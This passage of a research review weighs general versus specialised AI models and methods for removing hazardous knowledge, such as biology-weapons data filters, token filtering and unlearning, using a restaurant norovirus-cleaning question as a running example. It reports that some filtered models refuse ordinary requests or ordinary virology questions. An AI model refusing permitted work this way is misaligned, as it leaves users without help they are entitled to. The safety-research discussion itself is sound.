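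Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma, its medical counterpart. Each model answered 1,273 medical licensing questions three times with the same prompts. MedGemma got 53.3% right, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma 3. The models are the same size, but only MedGemma had extra medical training, which could explain the difference.

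The gain from training a model on one topic is often smaller than the difference between two general models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than the general models they were built from. But Qwen3-8B, which had no special medical training, had the highest average score.

The gain can also disappear when the prompt supplies the facts. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), models were given the full text of a biomedical article and answered questions that required them to appraise it critically. Several general models scored higher than their medical versions, and only one pair, Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B, had a statistically significant difference in scores.

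The pattern in law is similar. The 1.7-billion-parameter legal model in *LegalOne* (2026) significantly outperforms the general Qwen3 model of the same size, again after additional legal training. In *LexRubric* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version beat several general models on open-ended legal tasks, but the strongest general models beat most legal ones.

*ChJGBench* (2026), which tests models on writing Chinese court judgments, found that the same 8-billion-parameter legal model was competitive in criminal cases but often behind large general models in civil and administrative cases. One explanation the paper offers is that criminal judgments are more uniform. If so, specialised training is most useful when the questions are similar to each other.

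Older legal models do much worse. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives average scores of 0.37 and 0.45 for two of them on the same test, compared with 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The legal models are built on outdated base models, so their low scores are poor evidence against specialisation. *CaseGen* (2025) suggests that training on legal text may also have weakened the models' original reasoning ability.

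The strongest result for a specialised model comes from German tax law. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), most general open models earned less than 25% of the marks on real tax examinations. The specialised model outperformed all but one of the systems tested, including several larger ones. It had trained on tax-law text, which makes up little of general models' training data.

Specialised training doesn't have to make a model narrower. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on German law hardly changed general ability. Gemma 3, at 12 billion parameters, went from 71.6% to 71.0% on the MMLU exam and gained two to three points on science questions. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), however, describes preliminary experiments in which it was hard to improve finished models' medical ability through further training without sacrificing general ability. That loss was an unwanted side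 effect, and nothing suggests that it made the medical answers better.

### One expert or all of them

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) come closer to the fair test by comparing models trained on one subject with a combined model that had access to the same subject's data and several others'. They began with a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of web text without news or creative writing. They then trained seven copies of it, the single experts, each for a further 50 billion tokens on mathematics, code, educational text, news, creative writing, academic papers or Reddit posts.

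The combined model has a separate module for each of the seven datasets. Each module starts as a copy of the public model's feed-forward networks and is trained alongside the originals. The originals and the attention steps stay fixed. Because every module is trained with the same fixed networks, the modules also work with each other. For each token, a router selects four of the eight sets of feed-forward networks (the seven modules and the public original). Anyone running the model can leave out a module without retraining the rest.

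The table compares the public model, the single expert trained on the matching subject, and the combined model.

| Test | Public model | Matching expert | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

Relevant data accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics, code and poems. The single experts also beat the combined model by about four to five points on these three tests, which looks like a benefit of narrowing, but the combined model was two to three points better on news and scientific literature.

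The experts probably lead because separately trained modules are hard to join. Before a final round of tuning on the router, the combined model had the same modules, and therefore the same knowledge, and scored 52.1 in mathematics, only a point below the expert.

A smaller experiment with four datasets supports this explanation. Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of experts on all four datasets together, using the same computing power as their modular method but half the data. It scored 49.4 in mathematics and 22.2 in code, compared with 50.4 and 22.4 for the single experts. With all the data and twice the computing power, it scored 53.4 and 27.0. Knowledge of other subjects evidently didn't prevent it from matching the single experts. The experiment used only 100 questions per task, so the smaller gaps mean little.

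Narrow training lowered scores outside the chosen subject, and sometimes on material close to it. Averaged over all tests, each expert on its own scored below the public model it came from, while the combined model scored ten points above the public model. On MMLU, which covers largely academic subjects, the expert trained on academic papers scored 33.8, compared with 55.9 for the public model.

Shi and colleagues also tested a design very close to allowing only one topic at a time, in which a language model reads each question and sends it to a single expert. In the four-dataset experiment, this design averaged 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which model chose the expert, compared with 47.8 for the combined model. It scored only 21.5 or 41.5 in mathematics because questions often went to the wrong expert, when one of the available experts could score 50.4. In the full combined model, MMLU scores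 rose as more modules ran at once, levelling off at four.

Leaving out one module, as a blocked-topic design would, hurt performance much less. Without the news module, the model wrote worse news stories but performed about as well on unrelated tasks.

In these results, the gain in accuracy appears to come from relevant knowledge added in training or in the prompt. Removing irrelevant text from the prompt also helps, but there is little evidence that removing irrelevant knowledge from the model does. Roland and colleagues even suspected that knowledge of hazardous subjects had improved their models' predictions of general text.

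Narrowing a model's scope can indirectly improve its answers within that scope when the developer has a fixed training budget. More of the budget then goes to the permitted subjects, as it did for Shilov and colleagues' filtered models. A company that trains a small model from scratch could benefit in this way. Switching off knowledge in a finished model can't have the same effect, because it frees no training time.

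## How much do ordinary technical answers depend on other subjects?

Narrowing a model's scope could be worthwhile for safety even if it doesn't make answers more accurate, provided it doesn't make them worse. Critics can argue that it will, and in ways nobody can list beforehand. Some questions obviously span two fields, but the critics' best argument is that a model's competence in any subject comes partly from texts about others. If so, removing one subject weakens answers that seem unrelated to it, and the user has no way of knowing.

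An answer can depend on another subject in three ways. It may need a fact, such as what bleach does to steel. It may need a general skill, such as working through a calculation step by step, which the model learned partly from texts on other subjects. Or it may need a new connection between fields that nobody has written down. Topic limits affect these differently. For example, a user or a search tool can add a missing fact to the prompt, but not a missing skill.

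### The norovirus question, line by line

The restaurant owner wanted to know why alcohol gel works poorly against norovirus, and what the kitchen can use that won't corrode its steel worktops. The answer begins with ordinary hygiene advice. Hand sanitizer does not work well against the virus and is no substitute for washing with soap and water for at least 20 seconds, according to *How to Prevent Norovirus* from the CDC, the main US public-health agency.

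Virology explains why alcohol gel works poorly against norovirus. Many viruses, including influenza, have a fatty outer membrane that alcohol breaks up, while norovirus has only a protein shell. Live Science's *What's the best way to kill norovirus, the 'stomach bug'?* says more loosely that alcohol-based cleansers work only on certain types of virus. *Handwashing Is Best Defense Against Spread of Norovirus* (2025), in the cleaning-trade magazine CMM, attributes the failure to the virus's tough exterior. A cook could follow the advice without knowing the reason, but one who knows it can also work out why the same gel is still useful against flu.

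A CDC fact sheet recommends disinfecting surfaces with chlorine bleach at 1,000 to 5,000 parts per million (ppm), or with another disinfectant that the US Environmental Protection Agency has registered as effective against norovirus. Choosing a strength within that range takes some knowledge of materials. A poster from Delaware Public Health District (2022) recommends about 1,000 ppm for non-porous surfaces such as sealed countertops and about 5,000 ppm for porous ones such as unsealed concrete.

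Official advice differs on how long the bleach should stay on. The Virginia Department of Health's *Norovirus Disinfection Recommendations* (2013) gives one minute at 1,000 ppm, CDC's current page gives at least five minutes, and Iowa HHS's *Cleaning and Disinfecting for Norovirus* gives 10 to 20 minutes. A good answer would point the owner to the product label.

Mixing the bleach solution takes arithmetic. For about 1,000 ppm in a gallon of water, University of Minnesota Extension lists a third of a cup of 5.25% bleach or two and a half tablespoons of 8.25% bleach. A third of a cup of the stronger bleach would give roughly 1,700 ppm, which is more corrosive to steel. The solution can also be too weak, because bleach loses strength in a bottle left open for long periods, according to Colorado School of Public Health.

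Chemistry explains two rules that seem to conflict. Virginia's guidance says to wash visibly dirty surfaces with detergent before disinfecting, while Multnomah County's *Gastroenteritis Clean-up and Disinfection Guidelines* (2016) says never to mix soap or other chemicals with bleach. Some cleaning products release toxic gas when mixed with bleach. The owner can follow both rules by rinsing the surface between washing and disinfecting, as the Delaware poster instructs.

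Knowing how the solution affects the steel takes metallurgy. A thin film of chromium oxide protects stainless steel from rust, but a chlorine solution left on the steel can break through the film and cause pits. The owner should therefore use the weakest effective solution, leave it on no longer than necessary and rinse it off. Another option is a registered product whose maker says it is safe on stainless steel.

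The table shows what each kind of limit would probably remove from this answer, based on how the designs work rather than on measurements. These predictions assume that the kitchen-hygiene scope includes basic language and arithmetic, and that a virology block removes specialist knowledge of viruses but not everyday health advice.

| Part of the answer | Subject | Only kitchen hygiene allowed | All virology blocked | Only hazardous virology blocked |
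|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel works poorly | Hygiene | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Why it works poorly | Virology | Lost or vague | Lost or vague | Kept |
| Which disinfectant, and for how long | Hygiene | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| How much bleach to pour | Arithmetic | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| What not to mix with it | Chemistry | Rule kept, reason lost | Kept | Kept |
| How to protect the steel | Metallurgy | Partly lost | Kept | Kept |

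Under the allowed-topic design, the restaurant owner could get an otherwise sound cleaning routine that pits the worktop. Blocking all virology would remove one explanation, but the advice would still work. Blocking only hazardous virology, such as methods for growing or altering pathogens, should remove nothing the owner needs. That assumes the developer can accurately separate hazardous virology from the rest. The Token Inoculation model's refusals of ordinary virology questions showed that this is difficult.

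Even the advice about steel depends on metallurgy less than it seems to. Iowa's guidance on bleach has a separate entry for stainless steel, and Delaware's poster says to rinse any surface intended for food. These hygiene leaflets already contain the practical conclusions, so a model trained only on such leaflets could repeat them. This is probably typical of common questions, because when many people need an answer, somebody usually writes it down in one place. The counter-claim is stronger for unusual questions. If the same kitchen had a copper bar top, the leaflets might not mention it, and the model would have to work out the answer from its knowledge of copper.

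### Tracing a skill to its sources

It is much harder to tell which subject a model learned a skill from. One approach is to look for the training documents that made a particular answer more likely. Measuring a document's effect exactly would require removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, a method from statistics.

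Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that give the lowest average loss. If one document *x* now receives slightly more weight in that average, the best parameters shift slightly, and so does the log-probability *f* of the answer. The influence of *x* is the rate at which *f* changes as the extra weight grows from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

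Here ∇𝓛 contains the change in the document's loss for a small change in each parameter, and ∇*f* contains the same for the answer's log-probability. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move. For example, if a model had a single parameter, with ∇*f* = 2, ∇𝓛 = −3 and *H* = 6, the influence would be −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. Giving the document an extra weight of 0.01 would then raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.01. A negative influence means the document made the answer less likely.

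For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it by treating the layers as independent and including only the feed-forward parameters.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored five million training documents for their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions were simple, covering two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

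The models learned facts and skills from different kinds of document. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to demonstrate a procedure. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in equations or in code, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, even when the numbers in the questions differed.

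This supports the critics in one respect, because some of the procedures came from programming. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common among the top documents as in the training data, and other code sources were about twice as common. But these sources were similarly overrepresented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers, so code did not always help.

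Two other findings weaken the argument that removing a subject damages skills everywhere. Documents that helped with one type of mathematics generally had no similar effect on another type, so the skills were fairly narrow. The procedures also appeared in more than one subject. Among the top documents for slopes, Ruis and colleagues found 13 that gave the equations and seven that implemented them in code, so a model trained without the code could still have learned the method from the mathematics. Removing a subject should therefore eliminate facts recorded only there but preserve skills that many other subjects teach.

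Ruis and colleagues could search only a small sample of the training data. They say the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in it, though they think this is unlikely. They also left out the later instruction training.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined that later stage in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples. Examples from each subject had the most influence on answers in that subject, but many also helped with the other. Among the mathematics examples, hard problems and those written in symbols helped most with programming.

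They then changed the training data of a second model based on what they had found, making the mathematics harder and the programming easier. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of three correct answers, and its programming score rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. Because they changed both subjects at once, the result also can't show how much either subject contributed to the other.

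Influence scores are uncertain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple text search identifies the relevant training documents better than gradient-based methods on some tests and worse on others. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a ranking of influential documents as a list of subjects to keep.

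### Does training on code improve other reasoning?

A more direct method is to train models with and without a subject and compare them. Researchers have done this most often with computer code, because many suspected that learning code improves general reasoning. If that were true, limiting a model's knowledge of code could make its answers worse in unrelated fields.

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reported that a model trained on code and ordinary text did better on most reasoning tasks than one trained on ordinary text alone. A later critique pointed out that the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on about 26.5 billion, so the benefit may have come from the extra text. *To Code or Not To Code?* controlled for the amount of text and still found that adding code produced relative gains of up to 8.2% in reasoning and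 4.2% in general knowledge.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested whether training on code helps a model learn mathematics. A model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics solved 21.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 20.5% for one trained on the mathematics alone, a small gain for 400 billion extra tokens. A model trained on the same code and mathematics mixed in a single stage solved 17.6%.

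Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) criticized the 2023 comparison in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*. They trained two series of models with 374 million parameters. In one, code replaced part of a fixed budget of 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained each mixture five times from different random starting points.

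Training on more code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured output, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula, so some skills learned from code seemed to transfer. But it could worsen performance on tasks that depend on grammar or word forms, and on tasks that test knowledge of the world.

The largest recent test mostly contradicts the idea that code teaches general reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code from texts that mix code with explanation. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another with the pure code replaced by more of everything else. The model trained with pure code was better at programming but scored 14% lower on average across the mathematics tests. The drop was close to zero on simple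 school problems and much larger on harder ones, including 23% on one well-known set of competition problems. These are relative changes, which can look large when scores are low.

Including mathematics raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered scores on a test of predicting what code does by 17%.

Much of this comes from subjects competing for space in the training data. The model without code was trained on more mathematics instead, which may be why it did better. Switching off a module after training doesn't free any of that space, so Zhao and colleagues' results can't show that a finished model would reason better, or even equally well, without its knowledge of code.

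Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies credited code with gains that came from mixed texts, such as a worked finance problem that includes a few lines of code. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained both models on the mixed texts and never tested a model without them. In a related experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise code-like structure and used it to select mathematics texts with clearly laid-out steps. Replacing part of the ordinary mathematics with these texts raised mathematics scores by an average of 17.6%, though scores on simple school problems fell by 6.3%.

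If models learn to reason across subjects from texts that mix them, filtering training data by topic can remove useful material. A tutorial that models an outbreak in code teaches statistics and programming as well as some epidemiology. A developer who labels it as virology and removes it also removes a good example of how to reason across subjects. Documents that combine subjects are also the hardest to label.

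Smaller studies also suggest that whether training on one subject helps with another depends on the subjects and on the amount and type of training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared existing models and estimated that ordinary language tasks benefit most when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training data. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because existing models differ in many other ways. In *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), fine-tuning on about 8,000 code examples often improved reasoning, especially when the code was moderately complex. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives rewards for correct answers. Practice on code made models worse at mathematics, while practice on logic puzzles made them better at mathematics but worse at coding.

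One subject's texts can therefore improve or worsen a model's answers on another subject. None of these experiments removed a small hazardous subject such as virology, which has far less text than code and probably teaches fewer skills that a model couldn't learn elsewhere.

### Joining two facts learned separately

The counter-claim also assumes that a model trained on many subjects can join what it learned in one to what it learned in another. Researchers test this with two-hop questions, which need one fact to find an intermediate answer and another to get from there to the final one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes each fact as a relation *r* that leads from one entity *e* to the next:

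$$e_1=r_0(e_0),\qquad e_2=r_1(e_1)$$

Suppose someone asks which household disinfectant breaks down norovirus's outer layer. The answer combines two facts: norovirus's outer layer is a protein shell, and bleach breaks down that shell. The protein shell is the bridge entity because it links the two facts. A model that answers without first writing about the shell has to identify it and use it within its neural network layers.

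Models often fail at two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the research on this failure, known as the compositionality gap. The order of the layers may be part of the explanation. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a model works out the first step in its earlier layers and passes the answer to later layers for the second. But studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that the later layers often don't use the first answer even when the earlier layers have found it.

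*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models can do some multi-hop reasoning without writing out the steps, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that learning to do so takes a great deal of training data.

A harder test uses bridges that never appeared in any two-hop training example, which is closer to joining two fields for the first time. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial set of texts with such questions. A standard model and two designs that pass information through the same layers repeatedly answered almost none of them.

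Zhang and Chen then designed models that feed the bridge entity into a second pass as an ordinary token. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When one of these models was trained on every token, as real language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

Two-hop questions are much easier for a model that writes out the intermediate step. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a new method for reasoning internally did about as well on these questions as one that wrote out its steps. The other methods without written steps were behind by more than 20% on one version of the test and 7% on another.

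These results show that a broad model doesn't reliably connect the facts it knows, but it can use each one in turn if it has them all and writes out its reasoning. A topic limit that removes one fact can therefore keep the model from reaching the answer. A user can supply the fact by adding a sentence such as "norovirus has a protein shell and no membrane", but only if they know what is missing. Most of these experiments used small models or artificial facts, so larger models may connect facts more reliably.

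A model may be able to learn to combine facts without seeing worked examples from every subject. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained small models on isolated facts, only some of which also appeared in step-by-step worked examples. Mixing isolated facts with worked examples could work better than using either alone. If the same holds for large models, a developer could remove a hazardous field's worked examples from the training data without making the model much worse at reasoning in general.

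### New connections between fields

The best-known example of a connection that nobody had written down is from medicine. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist, compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's disease, in which cold causes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes to close. Fish oil researchers had reported that the oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and Raynaud's researchers had reported that patients' blood was often abnormally viscous. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson connected their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

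Doctors soon tested the idea in a double-blind trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Decades later, the evidence is still modest. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* lists fish oil among supplements with preliminary evidence of benefit, particularly for Raynaud's that isn't caused by another disease.

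Unusual combinations also appear in influential research more generally. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) analysed 17.9 million scientific papers and judged how unusual each one was by the earlier work it combined. A follow-up, *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2015), describes the measure, which treats a combination as unusual when a paper cites two sources that other papers rarely cite together.

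Papers that were mostly very conventional but included a few unusual combinations were twice as likely to be highly cited. This supports adding a little breadth to deep knowledge of one field, although citations measure attention as well as quality.

Swanson's discovery and Uzzi and colleagues' analysis concern research, whereas a restaurant owner who asks about disinfectant needs an answer that is already known. The two studies are good reasons not to give a scientist a model that knows only rheumatology or only nutrition, since neither model would contain both halves of Swanson's idea. A model that lacked only virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would still contain both. Blocking those subjects could prevent discoveries that involve them, but the people likely to make such discoveries are mostly specialists, who could apply for access.

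### Counting the questions that cross subjects

These studies show that answers can depend on other subjects, but they don't measure how often this happens with everyday technical questions. A researcher could estimate this from a random sample of real questions that users had agreed to share. Experts would write or approve a good answer to each question, split it into claims as in the norovirus example, and label each claim with the subject it needs. The share of questions whose answers include at least one essential claim from outside the main subject would indicate how many answers an allowed-topic design could make worse. For a blocked-topic design, the researcher would instead count questions whose answers include an essential claim from a blocked subject.

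Labels alone would exaggerate how much the answers depend on other subjects, because hygiene leaflets already contain some chemistry and metallurgy. The researcher would also need to have a model with removable modules answer every question twice, once with the other subjects' modules on and once with them off, and check which claims disappear or become wrong. The comparison would also reveal lost skills if answers got worse even though no single fact was missing.

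The sample would have to be large. If 2% of 1,000 questions needed virology, the margin of error on that figure would be about 0.9 percentage points. But those 20 questions would be too few to measure how much worse their answers became, so the researcher would have to collect more virology questions. The count would also depend on how finely the experts divided knowledge. The kitchen question crosses four subjects if they separate hygiene, virology, chemistry and metallurgy, but only two if they group them into health and physical science.

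## What else is lost when a hazardous subject is removed?

Until someone makes such a count, the best evidence on the blocked-topic design comes from experiments that remove a hazardous subject and then test what remains. The simplest use data filtering, whose side effects depend on how many harmless texts the filter discards and whether the model can learn the same things from the rest.

### What a document filter discards

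In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that screens whole documents for text related to biological weapons, in up to two stages. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. A language model compiled the list from 15,231 research papers on hazardous biology, choosing technical terms that rarely appear in general text, and 6,178 terms remained after further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the flagged documents, and the filter discards only those above a chosen threshold.

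Two measures describe how well such a filter works. If *TP* is the number of hazardous documents it flags, *FP* the number of harmless ones it flags, and *FN* the number of hazardous ones it misses, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

On a labelled test set of 10,809 hazardous documents and 19,521 harmless ones, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It therefore caught about 10,600 of the hazardous documents and missed about 190, but it also flagged about 13,500 harmless ones, which made up 56% of all the documents it flagged.

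The classifier's test was hard because many of the harmless documents were ordinary biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. But hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in the test set, so a smaller share of the web documents the classifier flags will be hazardous. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the training data, or about 34.5 million. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter discarded only 0.94% of the 410 million. If the classifier is roughly right, about 89% of the web documents the blocklist flagged were harmless.

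The blocklist includes "pathogen", "antimicrobial surfaces", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics" as well as the names of dangerous viruses, so a food-safety page about pathogens and antimicrobial surfaces in restaurant kitchens would be removed from the training data.

### General scores after filtering

Discarding a harmless page does no damage if other pages cover the same material. To measure any damage, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked instructions. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, with extra harmless text replacing what the filter had removed.

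They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Jin and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version that hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

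| Filter (main training, then final stage) | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU exam | Everyday physics | Last word of a passage | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist, blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist, classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
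| Classifier, classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

All three filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but still about ten points above it when the options were shown, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers. Filtering hardly reduced general scores. The blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final stage reduced that loss to 0.1.

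The model with the classifier in the final stage averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered one on the four general tests. Nearly all of that gain comes from the seven-point improvement in predicting the last word of a passage. Knowing less biology is unlikely to improve those predictions, so gaps of a few points between these models may reflect chance or the replacement text.

These models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP test, and that model scored less than 20 points above guessing on MMLU. A stronger model knows more about neighbouring subjects, so it could lose more.

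### How an average hides damage nearby

O'Brien and colleagues report no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. That finding is limited, because damage is most likely in biology itself and in closely related health subjects.

Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU exam. If a filter lowered the scores on those ten subjects by 10 points and didn't affect the others, the overall score would fall by only 1.5 points. It would fall by the same amount if the model became 1.5 points worse at every subject. But a nurse would often get bad answers from the first model, while users of the second would rarely notice a difference.

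Researchers who tested neighbouring subjects separately, as in the experiments on SGTM and Token Inoculation, found most of the damage in those subjects. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the neighbouring subject depends on the removed one. The rest comes from removing the wrong material, and a more precise filter can reduce it.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents to try to train models that knew biology but not medicine. Their training data consisted of educational web pages, 18% of which a document classifier marked as medical. Only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so a document filter would have discarded the other half unnecessarily. It would also have left medical tokens in many of the pages it kept, because more than three-quarters of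 all pages contained at least one.

Suppose a page says that a restaurant closed after an outbreak of vomiting and then replaced its steel worktops. A document filter keeps or discards the whole page, while a token filter can block the words about the illness and let the model learn from the rest. Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

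The filter needs a label for every token, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computing term. Rathi and Radford took 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder attached to an existing model and used them to label a sample of text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on this sample and ran it over the full training data.

Rathi and Radford tested different filtering thresholds by training models with 521 million parameters on data from which the filter had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter thresholds made the models worse at predicting medical text, but also raised the loss on biology and other permitted text. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering raised the loss on biology less than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can make up for a very strict filter, because it needs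 fewer examples to learn the permitted subjects.

The advantage of token filtering grew with model size, across models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To match the largest filtered models' loss on medical text, an unfiltered model would need an estimated one-thirtieth or so of their training compute if they were trained with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth if they were trained with token removal.

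Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. In an invented example where loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ and *C* is the training compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one 19% higher.

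After some training on multiple-choice questions from other fields, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Their scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects did not fall noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

### An assistant without medicine

This loss would be unacceptable in a real assistant. Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. Another language model graded the answers, and the models with token filtering gave far fewer correct ones than the unfiltered model. The paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

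One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning that often comes from badly preserved food. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model with document filtering named other foodborne germs, such as salmonella. The model with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media all contribute. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that both involve temperatures below 0°C. These were small models, and the unfiltered one's medical answers weren't reliable either, but a restaurant owner would be better off with no answer about botulism than with a fluent, irrelevant one.

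Rathi and Radford don't propose to release an assistant like this. They chose medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine is also much broader than a safety filter would need. It covers symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and all of virology, though not public health or epidemiology. An assistant built this way could probably still tell the kitchen to use bleach, but it couldn't explain why alcohol gel fails.

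A developer could at least train the assistant to decline health questions. Some people expect this to be harder if the model has never learned the subject, and it was harder with document filtering. After training on examples of medical refusals, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and no more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

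The same explanation implies that a model with no medical knowledge can decline all medical questions, but is poorly placed to decline some and answer the rest. In a test of whether small models could tell neurology texts from infectious disease texts, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. This fits the argument behind Token Inoculation, that a model needs some knowledge of a hazardous subject to refuse precisely.

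Filtering that began only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective, so most of its effect comes early. Rathi and Radford infer that a developer could train one filtered model for the public, then add the removed subject at the end for vetted users. This would cost much less than training a second model from the beginning.

### Unlearning by disturbing representations or predictions

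A developer can't filter the training data of a finished model, so the alternative is unlearning. Basic unlearning makes the hazardous text less probable. Two other methods target the model's internal representations and its uncertainty.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP test in 2024, scrambles what the model computes when it processes hazardous text. Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text *x* at a middle layer and $r'(x)$ the representation after unlearning. The method minimises

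$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert r'(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert r'(x_r)-r(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is a text to forget, $x_r$ is a text to retain, *u* is a random direction of length 1, *c* sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight the retained text gets. In Rathi and Radford's version, *c* was 20 and α was 100, and training changed only the feed-forward parameters of three layers.

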